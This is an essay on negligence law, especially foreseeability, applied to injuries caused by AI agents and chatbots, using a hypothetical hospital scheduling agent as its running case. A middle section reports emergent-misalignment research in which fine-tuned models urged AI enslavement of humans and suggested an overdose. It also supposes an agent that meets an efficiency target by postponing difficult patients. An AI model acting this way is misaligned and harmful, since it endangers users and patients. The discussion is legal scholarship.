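# Foreseeability in Negligence Law and Liability for Harms from AI Systems

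## What foreseeability does in a negligence claim

A person who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care commits the tort of negligence, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A defendant in a negligence case generally pays only for foreseeable harm, meaning harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. Owen (2009) quotes an English judge, Baron Pollock, who wrote in 1850 that defendants should not answer for "consequences which no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct." Nobody can take precautions against a danger they have no reason to suspect. But companies that train AI models often cannot predict what a model will do, and lawyers disagree about whether such a company can be negligent when its model hurts someone.

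*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that relies on an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little or no human supervision. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family might sue the hospital, which is the deployer (the business that put the model to use), the developer (the company that trained and released the model), or both. Suppose they sue the developer, which answers that nobody could have predicted this mistake.

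In most states the family has to prove five things, which Cardi, in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), sets out along with who decides each.

| Element | What the family must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the patient | Judge |
| Breach | The developer's conduct fell short of reasonable care | Jury |
| Factual cause | The patient would have lived if the developer had taken that care | Jury |
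| Proximate cause | The death is closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless | Jury |
| Injury | The patient suffered a harm that the law recognizes | Jury |

Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause, and it plays a different role in each. A judge can decide a question that belongs to the jury, but ordinarily only if no reasonable jury could answer it the other way.

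### Duty

Most American argument about duty goes back to an accident on a railway platform. Two guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked the package he was carrying onto the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and full of fireworks. The explosion threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

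New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that even if the guards were careless toward the man and his package, they were not careless toward Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing that far away. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." He therefore did not reach causation, since the guards had done Palsgraf no wrong whose consequences a court could trace.

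Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty to refrain from acts that unreasonably threaten others. Someone who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether they hit the oncoming car or miss it by an inch. Andrews agreed that liability has to stop somewhere but thought proximate cause should set the limit, with courts deciding how far to trace consequences based on convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice." Courts would consider foreseeability along with distance, time and the directness of the connection. Andrews thought that once the fireworks exploded, injury to somebody on the platform was quite likely.

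The disagreement is partly about power. If foreseeability belongs to duty, a judge can end a case by finding that the defendant had no reason to anticipate the harm. If it belongs to proximate cause, the question normally goes to a jury. (The line is not perfectly clean, since Cardozo allowed that juries should sometimes decide the range of reasonable apprehension.)

The Third Restatement of Torts sides with Andrews. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts can choose whether to adopt them. The institute adopted this one in 2010. It excludes foreseeability from duty, makes it a factor in breach, and replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023). Under it, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and judges must justify exceptions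 on grounds of principle or policy. Arizona's highest court had already removed foreseeability from duty in 2007, and Wisconsin's and Iowa's did so in 2009. *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) examines the Iowa decision, *Thompson v. Kaczinski*. Kentucky and New Mexico followed later. Courts that remove foreseeability from duty argue that judges misuse it at that stage, and that juries should decide a question so dependent on the facts.

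Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, surveyed duty cases from every US jurisdiction and, by Abungu's account, found very few courts that leave foreseeability out. The rest disagreed about what must be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers looked to the harm, harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general. They also differed on how specific the inquiry should be. Most examined the particulars of the plaintiff's injury. Some asked whether the injury fit a class of risk that the defendant created. That test sounds broader, but it tends to lead back to the particulars because the judge still has to decide whether the facts fit the class. Only a handful consistently asked whether the conduct created some general range of harm and left the specific injury for proximate cause.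 The survey is fifteen years old, but Abungu finds that little has changed since.

The family's claim in the hospital case depends heavily on how judges in their state assess foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty. That the developer never dealt with the patient matters little, because Cardozo held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) that a manufacturer can owe care to people other than its buyer if their injury is foreseeable. The patient's position also differs from Palsgraf's, since an agent that schedules heart surgery most obviously endangers the people waiting for it. A judge who thinks in general categories should find a duty without difficulty. But a judge who asks whether the developer could have foreseen that this agent would demote this patient may well find no duty, and then the case would not reach a jury.

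It is uncertain how often this changes the result. Cardi predicted in 2005 that the Restatement would have only a marginal effect on outcomes, because judges would keep dismissing the same weak cases under a different label. Edwards (2024), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test*, used differences between states' precedents to test this and found that it made little difference whether courts considered foreseeability under duty or under proximate cause. It did matter whether judges or juries decided the question. Many states give it to juries under either element, but states in which judges decide saw increases in accidental deaths and infant mortality. Infant mortality is far removed from most negligence suits, so this is limited evidence, but it suggests that the choice between judge and jury affects more than courtroom procedure.

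### Breach

Once the judge has found a duty, the jury asks whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have. According to Cardi, the answer depends on how likely an injury seemed beforehand, how severe the foreseeable injuries were, and how burdensome the available precautions would have been. Courts sometimes write this balance as a formula. For example, pulling onto the shoulder to watch the sunset may be reasonable on an empty country road but unreasonable on the Long Island Expressway at rush hour.

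The jury considers the range of risks the defendant ran, not whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and pass out while driving home. One knocks down a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills the two teenagers inside. They will owe very different damages, but they are equally negligent because they ran the same range of risks in the same way. This approach also helps defendants, because jurors have to judge the risk by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and a terrible outcome does not prove that the danger looked large beforehand.

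In the hospital case, the jury would put itself in the developer's position before the release. It would consider how likely an agent like this was to rank patients wrongly, what happens to a heart patient who waits too long, and how burdensome more testing or a doctor's sign-off would have been. To contest foreseeability, the developer would have to argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated any dangerous misranking, not just that nobody predicted this patient's demotion. The broader claim is much harder to make about a product that decides who gets surgery first.

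### Proximate cause

Careless people are not liable for every harm their carelessness causes. Suppose the demoted patient, still waiting in the ward, dies when the ceiling collapses. With the right schedule the patient would have been in the operating room, so the scheduling error is a factual cause of the death. But falling ceilings are not among the dangers that make it careless to release a bad scheduler. The usual test, as Connecticut's highest court put it in a 1983 decision that Cardi quotes, is whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk" that the defendant's negligence created. Unlike at the breach stage, the jury now looks at the injury that actually happened, but only to decide whether it is of the right kind.

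Cardi and Abungu both write that a claim may fail at this point because the harm came about in an unforeseeable manner. Both cite *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1891), but in that case the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for the injured man. A furnace company's curved track crossed a railroad line twice. Through the engineer's negligence, the company's small "dinkey" engine hit a passenger train at one crossing. The engineer had already shut off the steam and jumped, and nobody was hurt in this collision. But the jolt apparently reopened the throttle, and the empty engine ran around the curve to the other crossing, where the train had stopped across the track. The engine struck the middle coach and injured Bunting, who was inside.

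The furnace owner argued that nobody could have foreseen this second collision. The court still held the owner liable, because the engineer was responsible for whatever his negligence might naturally cause, even if "the actual result might have seemed improbable" in advance, and because no independent cause had come between the first collision and the injury. The court used the word "foreseen" loosely, since it presumed that the engineer foresaw the throttle opening simply because a jolt was liable to open it.

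New York's courts were nearly as willing to find a strange sequence of events foreseeable in *In re the People* (1938), which lawyers usually cite as *In re Guardian Casualty*. Two negligent drivers collided in the Bronx, and the crash drove a taxi across the sidewalk into the stone stoop of a building, where it stuck. About twenty minutes later, a police officer and some helpers pulled the taxi free. A loosened stone that had been resting against it fell and killed Marsha Kuttler, who ran a laundry in the building and was standing some twenty feet away. Justice Callahan took the sequence one step at a time, and no single step was surprising. The drivers must have foreseen that somebody would have to move the taxi. They might reasonably have anticipated that dislodged stones would fall, and that a falling stone on a city street might hit a pedestrian.

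Two of the five judges disagreed. In *In re the People*, Justice Untermyer reasoned that both vehicles had come to rest, the accident was over "so far as human foresight could predict," and a new cause had then intervened. If twenty minutes was not too long, he asked, why not twenty days, and why not the whole building? The worry is fair, and the majority offered no precise cutoff. But the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, affirmed the result, according to an opinion in its later case *Martinez v. Lazaroff* (1979). The same court reasoned similarly in a 2016 case in which a calf strayed from a farm onto a road and a person died in the accident that followed. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2016), the judges let the claim go to a jury because the general risk and the character of the injuries were foreseeable, even though the farm could not have predicted exactly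 how the calf would cause an injury. Even Cardozo, in ruling against Palsgraf, had said that a person who launches a destructive force is not always excused because it takes an unexpected path.

A negligence claim can fail because the type of harm was unforeseeable. Cardi describes the standard example, *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia to the Privy Council in London. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. They should have foreseen that the oil would foul the docks, which was enough to establish breach. But a spark from a welder's torch lit a piece of floating cotton, which set fire to the oil, and the fire burned the plaintiff's dock. On the evidence in the case, furnace oil spread on water posed no foreseeable risk of fire, so the shipowner did not have to pay for the fire damage. *Palsgraf* is the corresponding example for an unforeseeable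 victim.

The heart patient's death looks much more like Bunting's injury than like the fire in Sydney. Death from delayed surgery is the kind of harm that makes a bad surgical schedule dangerous, no matter how oddly the agent arrived at that schedule.

### The level of generality

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it, which is called the level of generality. The patient's death is plainly foreseeable if described as an injury from a scheduling failure, since hospitals rank patients by urgency precisely because delay kills some of them. But no one could have foreseen the demotion of this patient on this morning through a combination of inputs that nobody had tested. Both descriptions are true, and Abungu expects plaintiffs in AI cases to argue for a broad description and defendants for a narrow one.

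The difficulty is much older than AI. Owen notes that everything is foreseeable in one sense and nothing is in another, and critics have long complained that a court can reach whichever answer it likes by choosing how to describe what happened. *Foreseeability Conventions* offers the partial reply that courts follow conventions about how generally to describe a case, so they have less freedom than the word "foreseeable" suggests. The cases of the runaway engine, the falling stone and the calf fit that reply fairly well. But the judges in the taxi case split three to two on the same facts, so the conventions cannot be very firm.

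The choice of description matters more with AI because of how developers build these systems. In conventional scheduling software, a programmer writes the rules, so when the software ranks a patient wrongly, there is usually a faulty rule that somebody could have checked. The developer of a trained model instead adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model does well on examples. Nobody specifies how the model will handle an unfamiliar mix of patients, and the developer often cannot explain afterward what it did. Emergent behavior is behavior that the developer neither programmed nor specifically predicted.

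Almost any mistake by a trained model is therefore unforeseeable if it is described narrowly enough, and hardly any is if it is described broadly. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable, and point out that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they mean that liability would be unfair. The ordinary rules for breach and proximate cause already favor the broad description. The narrow description has the most support in the duty element, at least in the many states where judges examine the details of the plaintiff's injury. Duty is also the element that Abungu most wants courts to change.

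## Whether harm from unpredictable AI behavior is foreseeable

### The unpredictability defense

The developer in the hospital case could describe the patient's death narrowly. It could also argue that nobody can predict what a system like its scheduling agent will do, and that the law cannot expect a reasonable person to know more than the people who built the system.

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed AI*, developed an early version of this defense around an imaginary air traffic control system called Alef. Alef consists of many small programs written by aircraft makers, pilots, controllers and sometimes other programs, and the mix changes constantly. It handles new problems by analogy to old ones, so it will sometimes pick a bad analogy. For example, it might learn that collision warnings sound long before a collision is imminent and start routing planes too close to obstacles.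 Engineers can forbid any particular mistake once they know about it, but they may learn about it only when it happens. Restricting Alef enough in advance to make it predictable would destroy the flexibility that makes it useful.

Karnow concluded that courts should treat Alef's bad decisions as superseding causes, later events so unforeseeable that they relieve an earlier actor of liability. He compared them to a mass murder at a McDonald's, for which a California court refused to hold the restaurant liable. He argued that liability makes sense for people who can avoid the injury next time, and that nobody could avoid Alef's mistakes without giving up intelligent agents altogether.

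*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes a similar argument about machine learning. A model may find an obscure pattern in a huge amount of data, or rely on relationships among more variables than anyone can visualize. Bathaee reasons that if even the model's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either. Bathaee sees this as a failure of the law and does not think developers deserve to escape liability. Bathaee worries that proximate cause will stop encouraging precautions and become "an arbitrary cutoff for liability."

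Benhamou and Ferland, whose work Abungu summarizes, extend the argument to breach. They think that if nobody can forecast all the ways a system might cause harm, developers cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough. A diligent developer might then have done nothing wrong even though its system hurt someone.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The main reply is that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not how it comes about. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. According to Abungu, Weil directs this advice at proximate cause. (Weil also argues for strict liability, partly because *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* counts the need to prove negligence among the shortcomings of current law.)

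Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the same point about breach, mainly when discussing deployers. A business can know that an AI system will sometimes give wrong answers, and what harm they would cause, without knowing which answers will be wrong. Herbosch compares relying on such a system to taking any other risk. Nobody expects a careful doctor to save every patient, but a doctor can still be negligent for taking an unreasonable risk.

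This is the ordinary rule that made the furnace owner liable for the runaway engine. Karnow accepts it too, writing that people are liable if they should have foreseen the type of harm that resulted. Under that rule, it is hard to see why Alef's builders should escape liability. Karnow's examples of what might go wrong include planes flying too close to obstacles and running out of fuel, and he calls the injuries from such systems "unintended but inevitable." Anyone who builds an air traffic control system knows that planes can crash. The McDonald's comparison doesn't help much, because the restaurant had not made the killer and put him to work. Bathaee similarly concludes too quickly that people who can't know how a model will decide also can't know what harm a bad decision could do.

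The reply works best for malfunctions, where a system does its assigned job badly, because the danger is usually clear from the job. Abungu imagines a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer may have no idea why the agent did this, but fire is an obvious risk of letting software control a stove.

The case for foreseeability is weaker for general-purpose models. Herbosch relies on the claim that current systems perform specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers, and concedes that future AI with humanlike general abilities might cause kinds of harm nobody could predict. Herbosch also expects the line between specific and general systems to blur as agents take on more tasks. To a considerable extent it already has, since one model may now write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser. Still, a developer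 that sells hospitals an agent for scheduling surgery would struggle to claim that it didn't know how the agent would be used.

It is easy to foresee that a third party will use a capable model to commit fraud or plan an attack, but courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Karnow collects cases with both outcomes. A California court held a landlord liable for failing to secure an underground garage where a tenant was raped. But in *Akins v. District of Columbia* (1987), a computer manufacturer escaped liability even though its negligence had allowed an error that led to the early release of a criminal, who then assaulted someone. The general risk that a released criminal will commit assault was not enough to make the manufacturer liable. A plaintiff suing over misuse of an AI model may likewise have to show that the developer had a more specific reason to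 expect it.

The reply is weakest for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The resulting harm may be unrelated to the model's task or to anything the developer had reason to worry about.

### An experiment that surprised the experts

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke et al., 2025) describes a clear example of unpredictable AI behavior. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

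On eight questions chosen to elicit misaligned answers, the fine-tuned model gave them about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. When a user mentioned being bored, one answer recommended a large dose of sleeping pills. The effect did not appear in a model trained on secure code. It also did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so flawed code alone cannot explain the change.

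Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The researchers also note that experts surveyed before the original result was published had failed to predict it.

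Suppose a company had carelessly trained a chatbot on insecure code before anyone knew about this, and the chatbot persuaded a user to take an overdose. The obvious danger of such training is that the company's customers will get hacked. An overdose is a different kind of injury, just as the fire in Sydney Harbour was a different kind of damage from the fouled docks. The victim's family could describe the harm as dangerous output from a badly trained model, but that description would cover almost anything a chatbot could do wrong. The company would have a respectable argument that the harm was unforeseeable, and the survey would be good evidence for it.

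The next company would have a much weaker argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Karnow points out that the range of foreseeable harms changes as people learn what a technology can do. A developer that fine-tunes a model on flawed examples today should know that this may change the model's behavior on other tasks, and should test for that. It is less clear how far the warning extends. The experiments provide little direct evidence about a scheduling agent that learns to meet its efficiency target by postponing difficult patients. A plaintiff would argue that this is another case of training with unexpected side effects, while the developer would argue that it is a new kind of failure.

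A developer's own risk report could be even more damaging than someone else's research. If a company writes before release that its agent might deceive users or ignore instructions, it will struggle to tell a jury that such behavior was unimaginable. But a long list of possible dangers doesn't show that any of them was likely, and likelihood matters for breach. Careful tests that found a low risk could help the company there, even though they prove that it had thought about the danger. Warnings have a similar double effect. Herbosch wants developers to warn deployers that their agents will make mistakes, and a developer that does so has admitted that mistakes are foreseeable. (This may also discourage companies from investigating risks in the first place.)

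### Abungu's proposal

Abungu rejects the unpredictability defense because developers choose to build unpredictable systems. The argument draws on work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar about abstraction, the engineering practice of defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, considers how to turn water and beans into coffee but not where the beans come from. Developers of AI models similarly aim for accurate outputs and let training determine how the model produces them. They could use simpler methods that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but usually don't because the results would be less accurate or harder to scale. Developers also choose to make agents independent. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify what to reward and let the model find its own strategy.

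Abungu wants courts to make it easier for people to sue developers over personal injuries caused by highly autonomous AI agents. The proposal would change how judges decide whether a developer owed a duty. They now examine the particular accident, but would instead treat any personal injury from an agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" as foreseeable. The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged, on the view that they already give both sides a fair chance.

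The effect on the hospital case depends on how the state now approaches duty.

| Current approach to duty | Example | Proposed change | Effect on the family's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges effectively presume foreseeability | Oregon | None | The family can establish duty, as it can now |
| Judges presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, can defeat it | The developer cannot escape by arguing that AI benefits healthcare |
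| Judges examine the facts of each case | New York | Judges treat the whole category of injury as foreseeable | The family need not show that this scheduling error was predictable |

The change matters most in the last group. Under current law, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unexpected interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under the proposal, duty would no longer block the family's claim, but the family would still have to prove breach and proximate cause, and the developer could defend itself by showing how it had designed and tested the agent.

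One objection is that unpredictability comes with capable models and is not really a choice. Abungu replies that deep learning is itself a form of abstraction, and that developers could reduce opacity by paying more attention to what their designs leave out. Abungu is not persuaded by companies' spending on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because they mostly treat it as secondary to performance. Abungu also rejects the defense that the whole industry builds models this way, since courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

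This reply is only partly convincing. A decision tree cannot do most of what a modern agent does, and Abungu concedes that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits. For many tasks, then, the developer must choose whether to release an unpredictable agent at all, and with what powers. That the developer makes this choice is a fair reason not to accept unpredictability as an excuse. But it doesn't prove that a safer design was available, which the family may need to show at the breach stage.

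Calling opacity a choice also doesn't make harm easier to foresee. A better argument for Abungu's rule is that malfunction, misuse and misalignment are now familiar dangers. A judge could accept the rule for that reason without deciding whether opacity is a choice.

Another objection comes from Esper and Keating, who criticize removing foreseeability from duty. They think it is unreasonable to require people to prevent injuries they cannot foresee. They add that liability for such injuries is unlikely to produce more precaution. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still limit liability through breach and proximate cause. That seems right, and it disposes of most of the first complaint. (Esper and Keating also think that rules about duty should be general enough to guide future conduct, and Abungu relies on them for this.)

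On precaution, Abungu says that the law also exists to give injured people a remedy, and that making it easier to sue might encourage general safeguards such as more transparent models. The point about remedies supports strict liability better than negligence, because negligence gives injured people no remedy when nobody was careless. The point about safeguards is stronger, because a developer that cannot predict its agent's next mistake can still limit what the agent can do without a person's approval.

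The main effect of Abungu's proposal would probably be to send more cases to juries. Kentucky changed its approach to duty partly because judges there had been too ready to rule for defendants before trial. Abungu says careful developers can defend themselves later, but some would have to pay for longer lawsuits before winning.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Early lawsuits over chatbots have raised questions of duty and foreseeability but resolved few of them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including the negligence claim, and ruled that she had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida courts decide whether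 a duty exists by asking whether the defendant's conduct created a general, foreseeable zone of risk, which is close to the broad inquiry that Abungu favors. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider those questions.

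In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and attributed the death partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of its product. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of their son's messages about self-harm. If they can prove this, they won't need to describe the risk broadly to show that the harm was foreseeable, because the company's systems had detected signs of danger to this particular user.

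OpenAI made a related argument in September 2026 about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. This argument defines the harm very narrowly. It is plainly foreseeable that some user will ask a chatbot for help with an attack, but the case of the released criminal suggests that a court may require more than that. Much could depend on what the gunman told ChatGPT and whether a reasonable company would have noticed.

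### California's AB 316

California has barred one version of the unpredictability defense. AB 316, which became law on October 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). No earlier statute had explicitly dealt with AI autonomy as a defense, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

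The law leaves foreseeability open to dispute. Its next subsection preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability," and lets defendants argue that someone else was at fault. The wording is slightly odd, because defendants have to prove affirmative defenses, while foreseeability is normally part of what the plaintiff has to prove. But the intention seems clear enough. The California Legislature (2025) explained in another analysis that late Senate amendments were meant to clarify how the bill affected other defenses and evidence.

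In a California version of the hospital case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, which rules out the simplest form of Karnow's proposal. The developer could still present evidence, including the agent's unpredictability, that no reasonable company would have anticipated a dangerous misranking. The family would then have to argue that the kind of harm was foreseeable anyway.

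## What reasonable care requires of an AI developer

### Naming a precaution

Carmakers are not negligent merely because they know that some buyers will crash. Similarly, even if the heart patient's family convinces a jury that the developer should have foreseen a dangerous misranking, they must also point to something that a reasonable developer would have done and this one did not, such as testing the agent on urgent cases or requiring a doctor to approve its changes.

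The best-known test for how much precaution is enough comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), here keeping the attendant aboard, with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. The answer varies with the circumstances, since a storm or a crowded harbor raises P. Hand also accepted that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes.

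Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so reasonable care requires a precaution only if its burden is less than the expected loss it avoids. Suppose a developer could run a $2 million test that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The test would reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million. Omitting it is a breach, because it would avoid $4 million of expected loss for $2 million. If the test cost $4.5 million, the developer could reasonably skip it, even though the whole risk amounts to $5 million.

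A developer that runs the $2 million test still leaves $1 million of expected loss. If the harm then happens, the victims cannot recover for negligence unless they can name another precaution that was worth its cost. (Whether the developer should pay anyway is the main question about strict liability.)

Courts rarely have such numbers, and a newly released model has no reliable accident rate. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They don't need to know why a model made a particular mistake. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts in car cases look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the overall fatality rate. Courts can assess AI developers the same way, just as they decide whether a driver was careless without studying the driver's brain.

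Weil thinks the need to name a precaution leaves a serious gap, because some failures come from emergent behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that in such cases "there is simply no reasonable precaution" for a court to identify. Not building the system would always prevent the harm, but courts ordinarily ask how carefully a defendant did something, not whether the defendant should have done it at all. For example, a driver who takes the scenic route to the grocery store puts more pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, yet hardly any judge would let a jury find the longer drive negligent.

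Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Social custom excuses the scenic drive, but no custom excuses releasing a model that might steal or kill. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. They say instead that they took reasonable precautions. (OpenAI's arguments about unforeseeable use concern what users did.)

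These examples show that a court can condemn a release, but the standard is hard to meet. A drug that is too harmful for anyone has no good use, whereas a general-purpose model may help millions of people and cause serious harm only rarely. If the model's benefits exceed its expected harm, releasing it passes the Hand test, even though somebody will still get hurt. So Weil's gap looks real for valuable models with a small remaining risk, but much less real for models that do more harm than good.

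### Ordinary care and customary care

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Bryan Choi (2024) argues that courts should examine the conduct of the people who build AI, whereas most regulation and most liability proposals examine the system. The EU's AI Act, for example, bases some obligations on how much computing power was used to train a model, and products liability concentrates on unsafe features. Choi worries that this focus on the system lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence case, the jury would ask whether the engineers were careful in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system.

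Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, a hobbyist and a paid expert must both know the techniques that a prudent model builder would know. Neither has to adopt research that has not become established practice. Following industry custom is not a complete defense.

The law defers more to doctors and lawyers. It holds them to customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession actually do, and the jury cannot find the custom itself unreasonable. The plaintiff usually needs an expert to establish the custom. If the profession is divided, a doctor who follows an accepted minority approach has taken enough care. According to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law defers because even good doctors lose patients, and jurors find it too easy to blame them afterward.

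Choi would extend this treatment to an occupation that meets three conditions:

- The work requires a lot of judgment because the science is uncertain.
- Bad outcomes are unavoidable even when practitioners are competent.
- Society depends on the service.

AI developers meet the first condition in part. They choose a model's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, but much of their other work is routine. They also meet the second, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong. Choi, however, thought in 2024 that AI was not yet essential. The article compares AI to early aviation, which lawmakers treated as extremely dangerous and subjected to strict liability until flying became safer and more common.

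Choi therefore concludes that strict liability is the most appropriate rule for now, but that once AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts should apply customary care where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they have reached a consensus. Ramakrishnan cites the article as suggesting a professional standard, which leaves out the initial period of strict liability. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, includes that period and agrees with it.

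By September 2024, Choi had shifted emphasis, arguing that fault should be the default and that customary care might suit AI better than ordinary care. AI has also become much more common since then, so by Choi's test the case for strict liability is now weaker than it was when the article came out.

The choice between ordinary care and customary care could decide a case. In March 2023 OpenAI published an account of the harms its technology might cause and its attempts to reduce them. Crootof points out in a Jotwell review that under ordinary care, a jury could find those attempts inadequate or decide that OpenAI should have released the technology less widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could credibly argue that it did more than most similar companies and therefore owes nothing.

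Customary care is hard to define in a field where practice changes within months. Suppose a developer releases an agent in March without a safety test that its competitors adopt in June. Under a customary care standard, the developer would probably win, because the test was not customary in March. Under ordinary care, the jury could still decide that the test was cheap and obvious enough that a reasonable developer would have run it. At a trial several years later, experts would have to reconstruct what companies were doing in March, and they might find that no custom had existed. Because there are few leading developers, they could also keep the customary standard low by all doing very little.

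Choi still sees advantages in customary care. Developers would have to testify about what their industry does, and courts could still punish practices that nearly everyone considers unacceptable. Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst practices, as some organizations have begun to do for cybersecurity. A court could also apply different standards to different decisions. It could defer to experts on how to train a scheduling agent but let a jury decide whether it was reasonable to sell the agent to a hospital without testing it on emergencies. That seems better than deferring to the industry on everything, since its customs are so new.

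### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Proving that a developer was careless can be expensive. The plaintiff may need an expert in machine learning, and many suitable experts have worked for the leading AI companies, have friends there, or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan worries that the cost and uncertainty reduce the settlements victims can expect and deter some from suing.

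Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could infer a breach from a model's clearly flawed behavior, without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The jury would not have to draw that inference, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the behavior caused the injury. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

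The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby. He didn't have to show what the workers had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Many states have a similar rule in products liability, under which an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect.

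One version of res ipsa requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan finds this unhelpful for AI and prefers the Third Restatement's version, which applies when such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. To make that easier to judge, courts could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

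A chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide has malfunctioned by either measure. Ramakrishnan reasons that its developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the chatbot anyway. The inference is strong if the chatbot does this readily. It is weaker if the chatbot does it once in a hundred million conversations after thorough testing, because no known method eliminates every rare failure, and a chatbot is much harder to run safely than a flour warehouse. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version of res ipsa loquitur, which lets the case reach a jury but leaves the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

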